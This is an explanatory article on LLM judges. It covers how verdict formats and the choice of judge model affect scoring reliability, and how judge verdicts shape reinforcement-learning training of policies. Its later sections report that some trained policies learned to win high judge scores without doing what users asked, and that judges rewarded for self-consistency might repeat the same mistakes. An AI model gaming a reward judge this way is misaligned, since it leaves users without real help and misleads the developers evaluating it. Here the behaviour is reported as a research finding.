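A researcher needs judgments of the same answers in at least two formats to measure the effect of format. In an early example, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate a small model's answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also compare them in pairs, in both orders. They then checked whether the ratings implied the same winner, or the same tie, as the comparisons.

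The model's verdicts in the two formats matched on only 42% of about 42,000 pairs. With the same proportions of wins and ties, 38% would have matched by chance. People's verdicts matched on 40.6% of 500 pairs. Most mismatches were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners on 8.9% of the model's pairs and 14.2% of people's.

Some of the conflict is ordinary inconsistency. Even when everyone compared answers, one person's verdict agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie called by just one side as half an agreement. But the human results make it hard to attribute the conflict to a weak model alone.

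Later studies, including those by Wang and colleagues on TrustJudge and by Yagubyan, found the same kind of conflict in other judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time and InternLM2.5 20B only 16.9%, in large part because of frequent ties.

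### Separating the judge from the format

These studies show that verdicts can conflict, but not how much of the variation comes from the judge and how much from the format. To separate the two, a researcher has to have every judge evaluate every item in every format, then convert the verdicts to a common measure, such as how often the better of two answers comes out ahead, with ties counting as half. Here are invented results, in percent, for three judges on the same pairs.

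| Judge | Comparison | Separate scoring | Yes/no | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | **72** | 66 | 66 |
| Medium | **78** | 75 | 72 | 75 |
| Large | **90** | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| Mean | 76 | 77 | 72 | 75 |

Each result is the sum of four parts:

accuracy = overall mean + judge effect + format effect + interaction.

The judge effects are the judges' means minus 75, which gives −9, 0 and +9. The format effects are +1, +2 and −3. The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting 75 and both effects. For the small judge's comparisons, it is 60 − 75 + 9 − 1 = −7, so this judge scores 7 points lower on comparisons than its average and the format's average would predict.

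To find each part's share of the variation, the researcher squares that part in each of the nine cells and adds the squares. The totals are 486 for the judge (75%), 42 for the format (6%) and 120 for the interaction (19%).

A developer who already has the large judge can still lose 12 points by asking for a yes or no, even though the judge's share is 75%. Separate scoring has the best average, but it is the best format only for the small judge. The shares also depend on which judges are included. Without the small judge, they are 57% for the judge, 38% for the format and 4% for the interaction.

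With only one number per cell, a researcher can't distinguish a real interaction from chance. This takes the verdicts on individual items and, ideally, repeated requests. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to use such data with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. The example uses prompts and models, but formats could take the place of prompts. If each item's score is an average over *m* models, *q* prompts and *r* repeated runs of each combination, the error variance is

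error = *A*/*m* + *B*/*q* + *C*/(*mq*) + *D*/(*mqr*).

*A* measures how much models disagree about which items are better, *B* measures the same disagreement between prompts, *C* measures disagreement specific to one pairing of model and prompt, and *D* measures variation between runs. In Kishore's simulated data these are 0.154, 0.052, 0.072 and 0.108, and the variance of the items' underlying scores is 1.089. Reliability is 1.089 / (1.089 + error). A single request has a reliability of 0.74. Running it five times raises that to just 0.78, because repetition reduces only *D*. Four requests, using two prompts with each of two models, give 0.88.

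Kishore also built a preference for long answers into all the simulated models, and the method counted it as real quality.

### What crossed studies have found

Gondara and colleagues had three judges evaluate 15,406 answers in five formats. The format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often answers tied, and the judge for less than 0.5%. Across the three judges, the top answers tied on 77% to 78% of prompts when the verdict was accept or reject, and on 40% to 47% when the scale ran from 0 to 100. A two-level scale has to produce many ties, so a better judge can't solve this problem unless the developer also uses the judge's probabilities or repeats the request.

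The choice of judge model accounted for 22% to 50% of the variation in agreement with GPT-4's reference scores, depending on the measure. Without Nemotron, the weakest judge, that share fell below 0.5%, because the other two judges were about equally good.

Pairwise comparison also exposed a weakness in Nemotron. When it compared an answer with an identical copy, it declared a tie only 42.3% of the time, while the other judges did so more than 95% of the time. Its top choice matched GPT-4's on 53.7% of prompts when it scored answers from 0 to 100, but on only 37.8% when it compared every pair, barely above the 35.7% expected from random choice. DeepSeek's match rate fell less, from 60.7% to 54.4%. The comparisons used a fixed order, which probably explains part of both drops. All three judges did best with the 0-to-100 scale, so the choice of judge here affected how much the format mattered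 but not which format was best.

In other studies, the best approach did depend on the judge. Liu and colleagues found that PrePair, which analyses each answer separately before comparing them, was the best protocol for weak judges, but that strong judges did better when they first wrote criteria and a reference answer. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variation in scores to the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to their interaction. One judge that was unusually harsh with the plainest prompt contributed to that interaction. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents' tool use, even the direction of the prompt's effect on hard tasks depended on which judge assessed which model.

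Changing the judge model can shift scores a lot while having little effect on their order. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 judges score the same 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's, but all 12 had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Averaging over more questions doesn't remove these differences in severity. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in severity made up over 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score when only one judge scored it. Changing the judge can therefore move many answers across a pass mark without improving best-of-N selection.

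Changing the prompt can also change a pass rate, even with a strong judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of a prompt for deciding whether responses were harmful. The measured rate of harmful responses changed by up to 24.2 points, and by up to 20.1 points when only the surface wording differed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and their accuracy rarely depended on the design. But detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Since leniency is a share of errors, these large shifts involve few verdicts.

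Stronger judges sometimes give stable verdicts when the format changes. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a large Qwen model gave the same verdict on 92.0% of conversations after a change to the output layout and an instruction to reason first. It agreed with other judges only 77% to 90% of the time. But *JudgeSense* (2026) found that, on all four tasks, judges were less consistent when a prompt was reworded than when the identical prompt was repeated. Within a single model family, larger judges weren't reliably more stable.

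A developer should choose the judge first, since a weak judge can be unreliable in every format. They should then test at least two formats with that judge on their own task, because the best format for one judge may not be the best for another. None of these experiments tested the strongest current judges in all five formats, so it isn't clear how much the format matters for those judges.

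## Does the format that judges best also train best?

In recent experiments, the format that gave more accurate verdicts has often not produced the better policy when used in training. Choosing the more accurate format makes sense for a benchmark, where the verdicts are the product, but in training verdicts matter only through their effect on the policy.

### How a group of verdicts becomes a lesson

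Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, often eight. The judge's verdicts give each answer a reward *r*, and a program computes the answer's advantage:

advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

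Suppose six answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, so the advantages are +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but learns nothing about which of the six is best. Zhang and colleagues use these rewards to illustrate their tie rate. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are ties between the six equal answers, so the tie rate is 53.6%. If all eight answers earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question, even though the developer had paid to generate and judge eight answers.

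Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge can be inaccurate and still train well. If three answers deserve 9, 7 and 5 out of 10, a harsh judge that gives them 7, 5 and 3 is off by two points each time, but the advantages are exactly right. Another judge might give them 8, 8 and 6, which is off by only one point each time but gives the best two answers the same score.

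Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gaps between rewards. If seven answers earn the same reward and the eighth earns less, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it fell short by 0.5 or by 0.01. Finer scores therefore help only if the small differences they add reflect quality rather than noise.

### Three changes to the request

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how the format of a judge's verdicts affects the quality of the verdicts and the policy trained on them. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B policies on about 17,000 medical or 16,000 science questions with rubrics, using the weighted rubric score described earlier as the reward. The judges were the small Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each policy on two tests in the field it was trained on.

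In the standard format, the judge considered one criterion per request, wrote a critique and then answered true or false. Zhang and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Two policies, two judges and four tests give 16 comparisons for each change. The table shows how often each change raised the test score, and the average difference in points out of 100.

| Change to the standard format | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
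|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true/false | 3 of 8, +0.4 | 7 of 8, +1.1 |
| Critique after the verdict instead of before | 8 of 8, +1.8 | 4 of 8 (2 ties), about 0 |
| All criteria in one request | 3 of 8, −1.2 | 3 of 8, −0.4 |

### Ratings and true/false verdicts

Ratings produced a better policy than true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. They also reduced the tie rate in all eight training settings. This is expected, since two equally weighted criteria allow only three different rewards with true/false verdicts but 21 with whole-number ratings.

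But ratings weren't consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons but were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings. With Qwen2.5-3B, they were more accurate in three of four settings but trained better policies in only three of eight comparisons. So for both judges, the format that was more accurate in most settings tended to train worse policies.

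The two accuracy figures measure slightly different things, however. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, whereas a rating that misses the reference by one point still earns 90% credit. This partial credit may also explain why ratings looked more stable when Zhang and colleagues repeated a request, since a change from 7 to 8 counts as 90% agreement. Neither measure shows whether the judge correctly ranked the eight answers to a question, and GRPO uses that ranking.

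### Critique before or after the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also tried verdicts with no critique. Of the three formats, training with a verdict followed by a critique produced the highest test score in 12 of 16 settings, including two ties. Judges were also most accurate with this format in five of eight settings, so here the format that judged best tended to train best. Judges were more lenient with it than when they wrote the critique first, passing more answers that met a criterion but also more that didn't.

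The advantage in training came entirely from the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. That would explain why critique-first did badly, but not why the smaller judge also trained policies that were about one point better on average with a critique after the verdict than with no critique. Since a critique can't change a verdict already given, that difference must come from the wording of the request or from chance.

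This comparison also casts doubt on ties as the main explanation for the results. With the smaller judge, putting the critique after the verdict increased the tie rate in all four settings, in one case from 36.3% to 43.7%, yet the policies improved. In a more extreme case, GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without critiques while training Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions. In the first 80 training steps of one run, 69.4% of pairs tied and 38.8% of groups had no differences, compared with 34.8% and 6.2% when the critique came first. The resulting policies did at least as well as the critique-first policies on both medical tests. Ties waste computation, but a policy may still learn enough from the groups that do have differences.

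### One request for all the criteria

Judging every criterion in a single request cuts the number of requests from about 60 to eight when there are eight answers and a rubric of seven or eight criteria. But it reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

The smaller judge became more lenient when it judged all the criteria together. Its share of "true" verdicts rose throughout the rubric, but most for criteria near the beginning and middle. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. On science questions, the smaller judge's leniency came with a large loss of information. The tie rate for one policy rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of groups with no differences rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. That policy's scores on the two science tests fell by 1.1 and 2.2 points, a modest loss given that a third of the groups provided no training signal.

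### How far to trust the differences

Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. For each change, only five or six of the 16 gaps exceed the sum of the two standard deviations. These larger gaps mostly agree with the overall pattern. Four of five favor ratings, five of six favor putting the critique second, and all six favor separate requests. The overall result for ratings is weak evidence, because a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses 23% of the time. The 16 comparisons also aren't independent, because each trained policy was scored on two tests.

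The policies were also very small. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter policy, but reported only its best checkpoint under each format, with no measure of variation. Ratings gave the higher score on three of four tests, while separate and joint requests each did so on two. Putting the critique second scored at most 0.9 points higher than putting it first on three tests, and 3.5 points lower on the fourth.

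Models did all the grading, without human graders. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 provided the reference labels. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the final policies and checked whether critiques supported their verdicts. Policies trained by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model in the same family, may have learned to give answers that GPT-OSS models happen to rate highly.

Zhang and colleagues also used judges to improve answers without further training, but they didn't vary the verdict format in these tests. The judge read the whole rubric and gave each candidate answer one score from 0 to 100. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers raised the average score by 7.8 points, and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. The final grader used the same rubric as the judge, which makes the gains easier to achieve.

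Judges were less reliable when they had to score how promising unfinished answers were. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered science questions while GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly chose which of four partial answers it should continue. The final answers averaged 40.5, compared with 55.1 when Llama wrote answers without this guidance. A judge that can pick a good finished answer may still be poor at predicting which partial answer will lead to one.

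### Judges that reason before scoring

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that a judge's accuracy does not always predict its value in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. The team then used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

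The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | High |

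The third and fourth judges agreed with the standard almost equally often but had opposite effects on the policies. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B raised the 14B judge's agreement but did not prevent the poor result. By the end of training, all the judges gave their own policies nearly full marks, so poor results did not show in the training reward. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline and let the policies reach a higher peak first, which suggests that a developer could benefit from stopping early.

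The high scores in the last two rows don't show that those policies became more helpful. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a policy had learned to get high scores from the judge without doing what users asked. Changing the judge's prompt several times didn't fix this. The judge scores many thousands of a policy's answers during training, so the policy can learn to exploit weaknesses that don't show up in a test on a fixed set of answers.

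*QUBRIC* (2026) found that the choice of judge mattered much less when the judge applied a detailed rubric. Training with three different judges produced comparable policies, and a 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter one. *QUBRIC* concludes that how reliably a judge applies a given rubric, and how well it can distinguish between answers with it, matter more than the judge's general capability. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded these policies, so the result depends on another AI judge being hard to fool into giving high grades.

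### Separate scores and comparisons in training

Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with judges that compared answers. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat, so in a group of eight, an answer that beat five of the other seven earned 5/7, or about 0.71. If the judge rules once on each pair and can't declare a tie, the eight rewards can't all be equal, because each answer would need to win 3.5 comparisons.

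Some groups may still not teach the model anything useful. The earlier experiments on equal-quality answers showed that judges comparing two answers usually pick a winner even when neither is better, and GRPO turns these arbitrary choices into advantages. Comparison also needs many more requests. Training with it took about six times as long on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues tried it on a smaller scale.

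The format made less difference than whether the judge reasoned. With comparisons, as with separate scores, only the reasoning judge produced a policy that GPT-OSS-120B rated highly, and in both cases the policy had learned to produce answers that judges rate highly. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy trained on comparisons scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, while a policy trained on separate scores got 89.6% and 39.1%. The comparison judge was twice as large as the scoring judge, so the gap on hard prompts may not come from the format. These percentages also measure how well the policies satisfy GPT-4.1's criteria more than the quality of their answers.

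### Training a judge to agree with itself

If a judge's separate scores and comparisons conflict, a developer can't know which to use as a reward. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, tried to remove this conflict through training. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow explicit rubrics, then to ignore features such as answer order and length, and finally to give consistent verdicts across formats. Its separate scores and comparisons agreed on 65.5% of their test items, up from 60.6% for the original model. The other models they tested ranged from 46.0% to 54.2%.

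The trained judge still contradicted itself on about a third of the items, even though the test items came from the same process as the training data, which probably helped. The reward in the last stage depended on how well each verdict matched reference scores, not on whether the judge's two verdicts agreed with each other, so any consistency was a by-product of accuracy.

Higher accuracy alone could account for most of the improvement in consistency. On the same test, the judge's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 71.5%. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, both formats are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent. The formats then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.664² + 0.336² = 55% of the time before training and 0.715² + 0.285² = 59% afterwards. That is a rise of about four points, compared with the five that Yang and colleagues observed. They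 don't report consistency without the final stage, so that stage's effect on consistency is unknown. Leaving it out lowered agreement with human labels on another test from 76.8% to 74.5%.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges in both formats using only pairs in which one answer was known to be better. To train separate scoring, they had the judge score the two answers in different requests and rewarded it if the better answer scored higher. The judges reasoned before each verdict. The table shows results, in percent, for 32-billion-parameter judges on questions with known answers. For strict accuracy, a comparison counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, and a tie between separate scores counts as wrong.

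| Training | Format used in the test | Strict accuracy | Order flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | Comparison | 65.2 | 14.5 |
| Separate scores only | Separate scoring | 69.3 | 13.0 |
| Both | Comparison | 67.0 | 17.0 |
| Both | Separate scoring | 70.6 | 10.5 |

Training on both formats made the judge more accurate in each, but its comparisons also flipped more often when the answers changed places. Separate scoring looks better in this table partly because of the strict rule. If a tie counts as half right, the judge trained on both formats is 75.9% accurate with separate scores, close to the 76.5% its comparisons averaged over the two orders. Averaging several scores for the same answer reduced ties.

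Whitehouse and colleagues don't report how often the two formats agreed. Their tests have known answers, though, which makes the gain in accuracy more convincing than agreement with another model would be. A follow-up, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), used a trained reasoning judge to reward a small policy. It reports large gains on mathematics and physics problems that ordinary answer-checking programs handle badly, and strong results on creative tasks.

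### Agreement or shared error?

Agreement between two formats is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, *a* is the average accuracy of the two formats, and *d* is the share of items on which they disagree. When they disagree, exactly one is right. Therefore,

accuracy when the formats agree = (*a* − *d*/2) / (1 − *d*).

If both formats are 75% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 37.5% of items, and the verdicts they share are right 90% of the time. If they disagree on only 5% of items, their shared verdicts are right 76% of the time. If they never disagree, their shared verdicts are right 75% of the time, so the second format adds nothing. For a given accuracy, agreement between formats is therefore weaker evidence that a verdict is right when the judge is more consistent.

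Rewarding a judge only for agreeing with itself could therefore do harm. The easiest way to earn that reward may be to repeat the same mistakes in both formats, which hides them. Checking each verdict against a reference, as FairJudge and J1 do, avoids this problem as long as the reference is right.

Changing both the format and the judge isn't always enough to expose an error. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on separate scores from a Qwen judge, and it went on to win comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. A developer comparing the two formats would have found that they agreed, and would have had to read the answers to discover why.
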